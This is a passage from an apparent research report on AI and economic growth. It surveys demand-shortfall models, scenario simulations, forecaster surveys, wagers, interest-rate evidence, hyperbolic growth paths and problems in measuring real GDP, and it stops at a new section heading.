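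Even if firms adopt AI quickly, they still need customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the danger of weak demand with an example that Cunningham suggested. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' nets and ladders, and they spend all their wages on food. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

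On an imaginary island that produces only fish and coconuts, somebody invents nets that catch fish without workers. The workers move to the coconut groves, fish becomes cheaper and output rises. Then somebody invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers now earn nothing and buy nothing, so only the owners consume, using 200 units a day although the machines could produce 10,000. Nobody has a reason to build more machines, and total output shrinks.

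Cheaper goods would not necessarily raise growth much, because people may not want much more of them. Artificial light became about 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s, but households did not use 40,000 times as much of it.

Imas turns the example into a model in which firms produce only what people buy. Without investment, output is

Y = B/(1 − m)

B is baseline spending, which does not depend on income, and m is the average share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Because one person's spending is another's income, a lower m reduces output by more than the initial cut in spending.

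In the numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Before AGI, workers receive 60 percent of income, so m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. With B at 38, output is 100. AGI then cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, which lowers m to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so B rises only to 40. Output drops to 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

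On these numbers, output would stay at 100 if B doubled, or if the workers received about 57 percent of income from any source. Wages would provide only 5 percent, so a public fund or the tax system would have to provide the other 52 percent.

### Saving can produce a boom or a slump

The owners' unspent money would normally pay for investment, and buying a machine creates demand just as buying food does. If people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates fall, which encourages firms to borrow and invest more. But rates can't fall far below zero, because savers could hold cash instead.

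In Imas's extended example, investment is 15 percent of output before AGI. It would have to rise above 50 percent to keep output from falling afterwards. Imas considers such a rise unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear. Without it, output drops from 100 to about 37.

Yet some of the models with the fastest growth rely on investment on this scale. Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy grows at 18 percent a year because households save 56 percent of output and all of those savings go into productive capital. Saving this much could produce a boom or a slump, depending on whether investors expect to sell what the new machines make. In an industrial boom like Binder's, machine makers buy steel and steelmakers buy machines, so demand could grow for years without much more consumption. Someone eventually has to buy the final product, but the buyer could be a government building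 up its army.

Too little saving would also hold back growth. A model by University of Pennsylvania economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gives annual growth of 11.7 or 2.2 percent, depending on how saving responds to automation, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Imas also discusses *Robots Are Us*, in which Seth Benzell and colleagues model successive generations. In their model, automation makes people who already own capital richer but lowers wages, so younger people save less. The capital stock then shrinks, and later generations are poorer despite better technology.

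Imas concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink. The share of income going to wages is more likely to fall gradually, which would leave time to respond. People have also kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and international travel, and rich owners might spend heavily on AI companions or on extending their lives. Governments would face pressure to support people who lost their wages. One option is a public fund that owns shares in companies and pays everyone part of the returns, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does with the state's oil wealth.

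Weak demand is easier to fix than a shortage of factories or power because it leaves machines idle. If a government sends people money, firms can meet the new demand without raising prices much until their spare capacity runs out. Governments might act late or do too little, so weak demand could delay 9 percent growth by some years. Imas thinks it could push growth toward the lower end of current forecasts. Weak demand would limit growth permanently only if people ran out of things to buy and governments refused to help.

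### Cyberattacks

An attack that stops a factory for a week lowers output for that week. Damage at a constant level would make the economy smaller without continuing to lower its growth rate. Attacks that destroy capital do more lasting harm because they act like extra depreciation. In the Y = aK model, losing another 3 percent of capital each year would lower growth from 12 percent to 9 percent.

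Past cyberattacks have been much too small to slow world growth noticeably. The White House estimated that NotPetya, the 2017 attack that halted the shipping company Maersk, did $10 billion in damage, or about 0.01 percent of that year's world output. AI could make attacks far more common and destructive, but it could also find and repair weaknesses before attackers used them. Attacks might slow growth more by discouraging adoption, if fear of them made firms unwilling to let AI run power networks or payment systems.

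### Growth, productivity and adoption in late 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*. An annual rate is what a year's growth would be if the quarter's pace continued, so the economy grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months. Growth of 9 percent a year would require roughly twice that pace. Quarterly figures also swing widely. The annual rate was only 0.2 percent at the end of 2025, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

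BEA had first estimated growth at 3.4 percent. President Trump alleged that the agency had changed the figure deliberately and called for an investigation, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). BEA attributed the revision mainly to new data on investment and consumer spending. Its separate income-based measure of growth was 4.4 percent.

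AI investment makes up a substantial part of this growth, but the national accounts don't list it separately. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 16.1 percent, according to Niu Zhanlin's report for the Chinese news service Cailian, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (2026). Business investment is roughly a seventh of GDP, so it added about 2.3 percentage points to overall growth. Equipment and software accounted for about 1.7 of those points. That category includes aircraft and payroll software as well as AI servers, but not data center buildings.

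Much of the AI equipment also comes from abroad. When an American company buys a server assembled in Mexico, BEA counts the price as investment and subtracts the same amount as imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Niu reports that imports took about 2.6 points off growth in the quarter. Production of AI equipment and software in the United States therefore probably contributed much less than 1.7 points.

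The AI boom may also have displaced other investment. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) reports that spending on computers and related equipment rose at a 37.4 percent annual rate in BEA's first estimate, while residential investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate. He attributes the fall to data centers crowding out home building.

Economists disagree about how much American growth has come to depend on AI. In *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, Kotlikoff (2026) calls AI essentially the only driver of growth in recent years. He writes that it is on track to account for two thirds of American net investment (investment beyond what replaces worn-out capital) by 2030. Josh Bivens, in a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, doubted that AI spending alone had kept the country out of recession in 2025. He thought rising share prices, by supporting consumer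 spending, had added more to demand than AI investment had directly. In either case, AI has so far increased demand, the reverse of what happens on Imas's island. That could change if share prices fell or investors stopped paying for data centers.

Productivity is a better test than GDP of whether AI is already making work more efficient, since building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody uses it. Over the long run, American output per hour has grown by about 2 percent a year. With hours worked growing by 1 percent a year, output per hour would have to rise by about 8 percent a year for the economy to grow at 9 percent. In late November, Wolfers (2026) wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that "we're still waiting for AI's productivity boom."

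Census Bureau surveys show that AI use varies widely between American industries and is highest in the information sector, which includes software and publishing firms. This difference supports Moll and Imas's suspicion that people who expect double-digit growth are extrapolating from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

However, the number of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work has changed. A restaurant that writes its menu with a chatbot counts as a user, just like a software company that has rebuilt its business around AI. Surveys that count users also can't show whether firms are holding back because AI can't yet do the whole job or because they don't want to reorganize. AGI would remove the first obstacle, but if the second is the main one, adoption might take much longer.

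## What whole-economy simulations, forecasters and markets expect

Slow tasks, construction and adoption all affect growth at once, so a forecast has to combine their effects. Some economists simulate a whole economy. Others ask people for their best guesses, or infer expectations from bets and investments. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts made in the three years after ChatGPT's launch put AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade at anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

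### How much work AI does

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He projected that over ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6 percent of tasks, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying these two figures gives a rise in total factor productivity of roughly 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

Acemoglu's estimate amounts to about 0.07 percentage points a year (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). He judged that most of the tasks within AI's reach were of low value or too hard for it to do reliably. He was assessing the AI of the early 2020s, so his estimate is not a forecast about AGI and is now mainly of historical interest.

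The multiplication itself is still useful. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, use a version of it to compare three possible paths for the American economy up to the start of 2030:

rise in productivity ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labor's share of income, m is the share of tasks that AI can affect, d is how often people use AI for those tasks, and a is the gain from each use, measured as a logarithm.

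| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain each time (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The share of work done with AI is 7.5 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, while the gain from each use is less than three times as large. Most of the difference in growth therefore comes from how much work is done with AI. In the modest scenario, productivity rises 0.7 percent by 2030. Acemoglu estimates the same gain, but over ten years.

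GDP rises by more than productivity because AI makes capital more profitable, which attracts investment. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56 percent more capital in 2030 than it would without AI. This figure assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns. If it grew by only 1 percent, GDP would be 21 percent higher than without AI, rather than 32 percent.

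Growth passes 9 percent only in the extreme scenario, where GDP rises by 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10 percent a year. But most of this is a one-time rise in the level of GDP rather than a lasting increase in its growth rate. In the model, AI can do work only in cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers, and growth would slow as AI approached that ceiling. Faster research contributes very little, partly because research still needs physical work. Ideas grow by 2.0 percent a year instead of 1.7 percent. Korinek and colleagues also left out some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model can't produce a singularity and can't show whether one could happen.

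Even the extreme scenario falls well short of AGI, since its AI does only about half of today's cognitive work and its robots don't improve quickly. The scenario shows that growth could pass 9 percent a year before AGI arrives if AI spreads fast enough, but Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

Weak demand can't slow growth in this model either. In the extreme scenario, 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030, but firms still sell everything they can produce. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects more broadly that research on AI and growth nearly always focuses on how much AI could raise productivity, and rarely on what people would use the extra productivity for. She argues that growth reflects the satisfaction of human needs and wants, so AI's effect on growth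 depends on whether it gives people new things worth having.

### Simulations of much greater automation

Epoch AI's GATE model simulates the world economy. Investors choose how much to spend on AI, and the spending buys more chips, better chips and better software. These increase the number of AI workers and the share of tasks they can do. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so slow progress on some tasks limits the gains from faster progress on others.

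Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year once AI is able to do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires it to be able to do 50 to 70 percent. They had expected the Baumol effect to slow growth more than this, so they added three obstacles:

- AI companies receive only part of the value that their research creates.
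- Investors think there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other ones.

With all three obstacles in place, the simulated world economy still grew 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and growth became explosive around full automation.

The model's least realistic result is its level of investment. In GATE, the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and automating all their work sooner is worth an enormous sum. By comparison, Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made $448 billion of capital investments in 2025, less than 2 percent of GATE's figure. Adding the first two obstacles only reduces the model's figure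 to about 15 percent of world output.

Potlogea and Ho's two possible explanations are that the world is investing too little in AI and that the model is missing something investors can see. In either case, GATE's timing is doubtful, because an economy that invests a fiftieth as much will automate its tasks much later and more gradually. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE also leaves out robotics and slow adoption, which would lower its forecasts, and improvements in technology outside AI, which would raise them.

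In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) goes further and assumes that AI can do every job, including research, at least as well as people. Firms in this "Agent World" can create more AI workers by buying more computing hardware. Sytsma compares it from 2025 to 2045 with a "Tool World", where AI only helps people do their work.

Many of the inputs are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values from wide ranges. Across the runs, one AI worker produces as much as one to ten people, and annual spending on new computing hardware ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP. The number of AI workers that a given amount of hardware can run varies a thousandfold.

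Tool World grows by 2.0 percent a year on average. Agent World averages 5.8 percent, but a few runs with extremely fast growth raise this average, and the median is 4.6 percent. The gap between the two worlds averages 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World because its AI workers are few and inefficient.

In a typical run, growth averages well below 9 percent over twenty years, even though AI can do everything. But growth speeds up as AI workers multiply. If it rose in a straight line from 2 percent in 2025, an average of 4.6 percent would mean growth of about 7 percent by 2045, and an average of 5.8 percent would mean nearly 10 percent. Growth accelerates much more sharply in runs where AI makes up more than 90 percent of all researchers. By 2045, growth in those runs is over 15 percentage points higher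 than in Tool World.

The amount of work AI can do explains most of the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and the extreme scenario. Among models that already assume AGI, the best predictors of the gap in growth are the number of AI workers per unit of hardware, which affects their cost, and the share of output invested in hardware. Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy grows at 18 percent because its households save more than half of output, whereas Sytsma assumes total saving of 20 to 30 percent.

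### What experts and the public forecast

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Participants forecast average US growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, once with no conditions and once assuming that AI advances rapidly by 2030.

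The rapid scenario comes close to AGI. AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but the scenario doesn't specify how widely firms use the AI.

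The table gives median forecasts, with the two AI groups combined.

| Group | People in sample | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029 if AI advances rapidly | 2045–2049 if AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

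No group's median growth forecast comes near 9 percent. Participants also gave a high figure that they thought growth had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. For the late 2040s, if AI progresses rapidly, the median of these high figures was 7 percent among economists and 9.3 percent among AI experts.

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, so it had little effect on their unconditional forecasts. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies take decades to spread. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

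The low forecasts for 2025–2029 are five-year averages, which can include a year of much faster growth. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario ends with growth of 5.4 percent but averages only about 3.7 percent over those five years, the same average that AI experts and superforecasters predicted for rapid AI progress. Their extreme scenario averages about 8 percent but ends at 15.4 percent, so growth can exceed 9 percent in a single year even when the five-year average does not.

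The forecasts for the late 2040s are harder to reconcile with fast growth. By then firms would have had about twenty years to adopt AI that outperforms people at most tasks, yet economists still expected growth of only 3.5 percent. Some may have expected a boom to be over by then, and the survey did not ask about the years from 2030 to 2044. But the reasons they gave suggest that most economists didn't expect a boom.

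Karger and colleagues found that economists' growth forecasts differ mostly because economists disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. They were testing Cunningham's argument that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become, and they measured how much of the disagreement would remain if everyone assumed the same AI progress. Their result is consistent with the finding that models differ mainly in how much work AI does, because that amount depends on adoption as well as ability. People who expect equally capable AI can still disagree about how much firms will use it.

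People's views on AI can also conflict with their views on growth. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they ran the answers through their model, the median answers among the 3,259 people who answered every question implied growth of 5.3 percent a year in 2030, and a quarter of these respondents gave answers that implied about 10 percent or more. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median forecast was 2.4 percent. The samples and periods differ, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. People who forecast growth directly seem to start from past growth, and may not work out what their beliefs about AI imply.

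People inside the AI industry who publish forecasts expect far more. Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness* and thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Such views seem unusual even among people who work on AI. Karger and colleagues surveyed randomly chosen staff from leading AI companies, along with policy researchers, and the group's median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was the same 2.5 percent as the economists'. However, the final sample includes only 27 company employees, and most of the experts invited didn't complete the survey.

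### Why neither side moves

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the probability of future events. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially gave this a 5 percent chance, and the median AI expert gave it 25 percent.

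Participants then read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say, which gave them a reason to understand the opposing case. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' was still 25 percent (Asterisk, *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?*, 2026).

One possible explanation was that people had too many questions and too little time for this one. The institute therefore recruited 22 people with opposing views on AI for a follow-up study. Their forecasts did not converge, even after they spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize each other's arguments in a way the other side accepted.

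In the Asterisk essay, a sceptic who has spent years in this debate concludes that the arguments on both sides are too weak to change minds. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model produces either explosive or ordinary growth depending on its assumptions. People therefore rely on beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from experience unrelated to AI.

Two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree widely if they started far apart. Suppose both see evidence that is twice as likely in a world heading for growth above 15 percent as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should double their odds of such growth. Someone who started at a probability of 2.5 percent should move to 4.9 percent, and someone who started at 25 percent should move to 40 percent. Bringing the first person up to 25 percent would take evidence 13 times as likely in the fast-growth world.

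This account explains why the groups continued to disagree, but not why superforecasters became more doubtful after hearing the other side. The tournament also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the participants had not seen most of today's AI. Rapid progress since then should change both groups' views, at least on whether AGI is possible this century. It is weaker evidence about how AGI would affect growth, because the economy has not yet sped up in the same way.

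### Bets

In August 2026, five people agreed to the wager on whether US real GDP per person will rise 15 percent above its previous peak by the end of 2033. William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against the other two, so the sceptics risk four dollars for every dollar they could win.

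The terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* are meant to rule out accidental wins. They count only humans in GDP per person, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. If growth comes out between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties will wait for the third official estimate. The terms also adjust the stakes for inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

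Matthew Barnett has made two longer bets that world output will grow by 30 percent in a single year before 2043. Ted Sanders staked $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000, and the economist Bryan Caplan staked $2,000 against $500. The parties measure these amounts in shares of a fund or index of large American companies, bought in July 2023, because, according to Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett is right.

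Barnett argues that AI workers can multiply much faster than people. Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks stand in the way of any technology, and that political ones are the hardest to remove. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when building permits can take a decade. But the bet is about growth of 30 percent, which requires much less construction than a doubling.

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 20 percent, so if a dollar were worth the same whatever happened, it would make sense to bet on fast growth for anyone who thought it was more likely than that. But a dollar is worth less to people who are already rich, and fast growth would make many people rich.

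Suppose a bettor would be three times as rich after fast growth as without it, and would therefore value an extra dollar a third as much. Winning $4 on a $1 stake would then be worth only as much as winning $1.33, which raises the break-even probability from 20 percent to 1/(1 + 1.33), or 43 percent. A sceptic with similar prospects would have to pay out only when money mattered less, and so could sensibly bet against fast growth while believing that it had a 40 percent chance.

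Adjusting the stakes for inflation doesn't solve this problem, because it protects only what the money can buy. Staking shares helps more if share prices rise along with the economy. People may also bet for publicity, or to show that they take their own views seriously. The wagers show that a few well-informed people disagree strongly enough to risk money, but they don't give a reliable probability of growth reaching 15 or 30 percent. They are even less informative about 9 percent, which is well below both thresholds.

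### What interest rates imply

Far more money is at stake in the bond market. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected AGI to bring very fast growth soon, long-term real interest rates (rates minus inflation) would already be high.

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. Companies would also compete for loans to build data centers and factories. A standard formula for the real interest rate r is

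r ≈ ρ + η × g

where g is the expected growth of consumption per person. As in Korinek and Suh's model, ρ is impatience, and η reflects how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

Someone who earns and spends $50,000 a year, with ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, would expect to spend about $61,000 a year in ten years if they expected 2 percent annual growth. To give up a dollar today, they would want about $1.35 back in ten years, which is an interest rate of 3 percent a year. If they expected 9 percent growth, they would expect to spend about $118,000. An extra dollar would then matter much less to them, so they would want about $2.62 back, or 10 percent a year.

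Investors are uncertain. Suppose they think growth per person will either stay at 2 percent for the next thirty years or rise to 9 percent after ten years and stay there. The table shows the yearly interest rate they would want on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end.

| Chance that growth rises to 9 percent | Real interest rate on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
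| 50% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 7.7% |

A 20 percent chance of sustained 9 percent growth raises the interest rate by only about half a percentage point. As with the bets, the bond's payment is worth little to people who have become rich, so its price depends mostly on what happens if they don't. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect fast growth, though they may still give it some chance.

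Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5 percent in 2025, which is consistent with investors expecting roughly ordinary growth. The yield had been slightly below zero at the end of 2021, but the rise is not clear evidence that investors had begun to expect AGI, because over the same period central banks raised interest rates sharply to fight inflation and governments borrowed heavily. Those influences are large enough to hide an effect of AGI expectations of half a percentage point in either direction.

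Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that fear of an AI catastrophe should also raise interest rates, since people who expect one have little reason to save for old age. Low rates would then be evidence against both an imminent disaster and an imminent boom. They also found that, across countries, real interest rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth.

The argument is weaker if the gains from AI go to a small group. Office workers who expect to lose their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down even as the economy grew faster. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower in 2030 than they would be without AI. Investors could also be wrong. Someone sure that rates would rise could profit by betting against long-term bonds, but might have to wait years and cover losses in the meantime.

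In the extreme scenario, the return on capital is also low relative to growth. GDP grows by 15.4 percent, but capital earns only 8.3 percent a year after depreciation, up from 6.5 percent without AI. With the values used above, people who expected such growth to continue would demand about 16 percent interest to lend. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't connect growth to the return on capital, and that connecting them could raise the return substantially. More expensive capital would probably reduce investment and slow growth.

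Investment in AI is another sign of what investors expect, because companies would not build so many data centers unless they thought AI would earn the money back. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics of the AI Transition*, the economist Jessica Wachter estimates that productivity would have to grow by an extra five percentage points in total by 2030 to justify the spending. Over four years, that is about 1.25 points a year, roughly the size of the 1990s computer boom and enough to raise American growth from 2 percent to a little over 3. Wachter calls this case pretty pessimistic, because it assumes that AI brings no further booms after the current one.

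## What crossing or missing 9 percent would show

A recovery, a one-time gain or an economy of cheap machines could push world growth past 9 percent in some year of the 2030s without a singularity, though people who expect one would feel vindicated. Growth could also stay below 9 percent while AI transformed nearly everything else.

### Crossing 9 percent without a singularity

An economy recovering from a slump can grow very fast for a short time. American output grew at an annual rate of more than 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, when lockdowns eased, but remained below its level at the end of 2019. Measuring growth against the previous peak excludes such rebounds.

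A large one-time gain is harder to recognize. New technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms adopt it, so growth rises for some years before it falls. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy five times as large as it would otherwise be, and takes about 15 years to go from a tenth of its full effect to nine tenths. The table compares this economy with three others whose growth reaches 9 percent at the same moment. Ordinary growth is 3 percent, and the hyperbolic path has x = 1, so its growth rate doubles whenever output doubles.

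| Years after reaching 9% | Recovery from a slump | One-time fivefold gain | Steady growth from cheap machines | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 3% | 13% | 9% | 12% |
| 5 | 3% | 15% | 9% | 16% |
| 10 | 3% | 12% | 9% | 90% |
| 15 | 3% | 6% | 9% | infinite in year 11 |

For about five years, nobody could tell the one-time gain from the hyperbola by growth rates alone. Under the one-time gain, growth would then peak, at about the time output had doubled since growth crossed 9 percent. If the growth rate were still rising after output had doubled a second time, a gain of this size could not explain it, though a much larger one could.

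### Where 9 percent falls on a hyperbolic path

Rising growth after the crossing is still the best sign of a singularity, because every hyperbolic path has it. If growth starts at g0 and becomes infinite at the date t*, the earlier formula becomes

g(t) = g0 / (1 − t/t*)

The following calculation is original to this report. Growth that starts at 3 percent has tripled when it reaches 9 percent, so 1 − t/t* equals 1/3, and the economy is two thirds of the way to t*, the date when growth becomes infinite. Growth reaches 30 percent when 1 − t/t* equals 1/10, which is nine tenths of the way. The value of x changes the number of years but not these fractions.

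| x | Years from 3% to 9% | Years from 9% to 30% | Years from 30% to infinity | Rise in output by the time growth is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 16 | 7 | 9 times |
| 1 | 22 | 8 | 3 | 3 times |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1.7 times |

On a hyperbolic path, most of the time before growth would become infinite has passed when growth reaches 9 percent, but nearly all the increase in growth is still to come. A quarter of that time would already have passed when growth reached 4 percent, so low growth in the early years is weak evidence against such a path.

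The acceleration would also take time to become clear. With x = 0.5, growth would rise from 9 percent to only 11.6 percent over the next five years. Annual American growth commonly differs from its average by about two percentage points, so a good or bad year could hide most of that rise.

### Does an eight-year doubling come first?

Under Christiano's criterion, progress is gradual if world output completes an eight-year doubling before it begins its first two-year doubling. People would then live through years of growth around 9 percent before growth became much faster.

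Whether a smooth hyperbolic path meets this criterion depends on x. The derivation is again worked out here:

1. On the path dY/dt = cY^(1+x), each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^x, so each doubling takes 1/2^x as long as the one before.
2. The doubling that directly follows an eight-year doubling therefore takes 8/2^x years.
3. Doublings that start later are always shorter. The first two-year doubling starts after the eight-year one has ended only if 8/2^x is at least 2.
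4. This requires 2^x ≤ 4, so x can be at most 2.

With x = 1, the two-year doubling starts four years after the eight-year doubling ends. With x = 3, it starts about 14 months before the eight-year doubling ends, so the criterion is not met. The limit on x is the same in the original version, which uses doublings of four years and one year, because the ratio between the doubling times is also four to one.

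An x of 2 would be very high, since Roodman's best fit to history was 0.55. A feedback loop like the historical one would easily meet the criterion, which mainly detects sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for such jumps in the past, using the same four-to-one ratio. It found two apparent cases, both around the spread of farming. In one, world output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. But estimates for those millennia are too poor to rule out an unrecorded earlier doubling.

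Meeting the criterion would not show that a singularity was coming. An economy that grew at 9 percent a year forever would keep doubling every eight years and would never double in two.

The growth of AI might also not follow a smooth hyperbola. In a later discussion, Christiano considered an economy where AI output simply adds to human output. Suppose human output grows by 3 percent a year, while AI output starts at about 1 percent of the total and triples every year. The economy then grows by 5, 10, 22, 49 and 96 percent in its first five years. Its output barely doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The eight-year version of this condition is not met, because output rises by only about 44 percent in the eight years before the first two-year doubling begins. Meeting it would require AI output to grow by no more than about 90 percent a year. Growth in this economy also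 never becomes infinite, but levels off at 200 percent a year, the growth rate of AI output.

AI has recently grown faster than 90 percent a year on several measures. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that computing capacity grew by more than 200 percent. If these rates continued until AI rivaled human output, 9 percent growth would give only a year or two of warning before far faster growth. However, the rates might slow as AI took up more of the economy's resources. Today's AI also mostly works with people instead of producing output separately, and Christiano expects this to make the acceleration considerably more gradual. Even so, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance that the original criterion fails from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

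### How real GDP counts a fast-growing product

Growth could also fail to reach 9 percent because of how statisticians measure it. They use prices to add up bread, haircuts and computing, but prices change. The American national accounts calculate growth between two successive years at the earlier year's prices, then at the later year's, and take the geometric average. They link these yearly growth figures into a chained index, which keeps the prices up to date.

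The choice of which year's prices to use matters little for most goods but a great deal for AI. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year after adjusting for quality. Suppose AI makes up 0.3 percent of GDP, spending on it rises by 140 percent, its quality-adjusted output rises to 21 times its earlier level, and the rest of the economy doesn't grow. GDP would grow by 6 percent at the earlier year's prices, 0.7 percent at the later year's prices, and 3.3 percent by the official method.

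AI's contribution to measured GDP is nowhere near this large. Businesses buy much of AI's output to make something else, so GDP counts it through the price of the final product, as it does a baker's flour. For the contribution to show up in GDP, statisticians would also have to accept a huge quality adjustment, and a model that is 20 times better by some technical measure may not be worth 20 times as much to its users.

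On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, Trammell argues that real GDP is not really a quantity, because chained growth depends on the order of events. Imagine an economy that produces only books and wine. Some people spend all their money on books, and the rest spend all of theirs on wine. Book output doubles first, and wine output doubles later. If book lovers have 90 percent of the money during the first change and wine lovers have 90 percent during the second, measured GDP rises to about 3.5 times its starting level. If each group has only 10 percent of the money when its favorite product doubles, measured GDP rises by only 15 percent. Both economies could start and end with the same goods, prices and incomes.

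The growth rate of existing goods also can't measure the benefit of new products. If people consumed only horses, doubling the number of horses would double consumption, and an unlimited supply would make consumption infinite. Even then, people might prefer the life of a middle-class American today.

Trammell also describes a typical life cycle for products. People spend little on a new product while it is expensive, much more as it becomes cheaper, and less again once they have as much as they want. Most spending at any time therefore goes to products in the middle of the cycle. In a fully automated economy, production of every good could grow without limit, but the fastest-growing goods would be nearly free and would barely count toward measured growth, which is the Baumol effect without any human bottleneck. Trammell doubts that this effect would keep measured growth as low as today's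 forever, but thinks it could do so for a while, even as the world changed beyond recognition. Despite these measurement problems, he thinks it more likely than not that growth will become about ten times faster within 50 years.

### Free services and leisure

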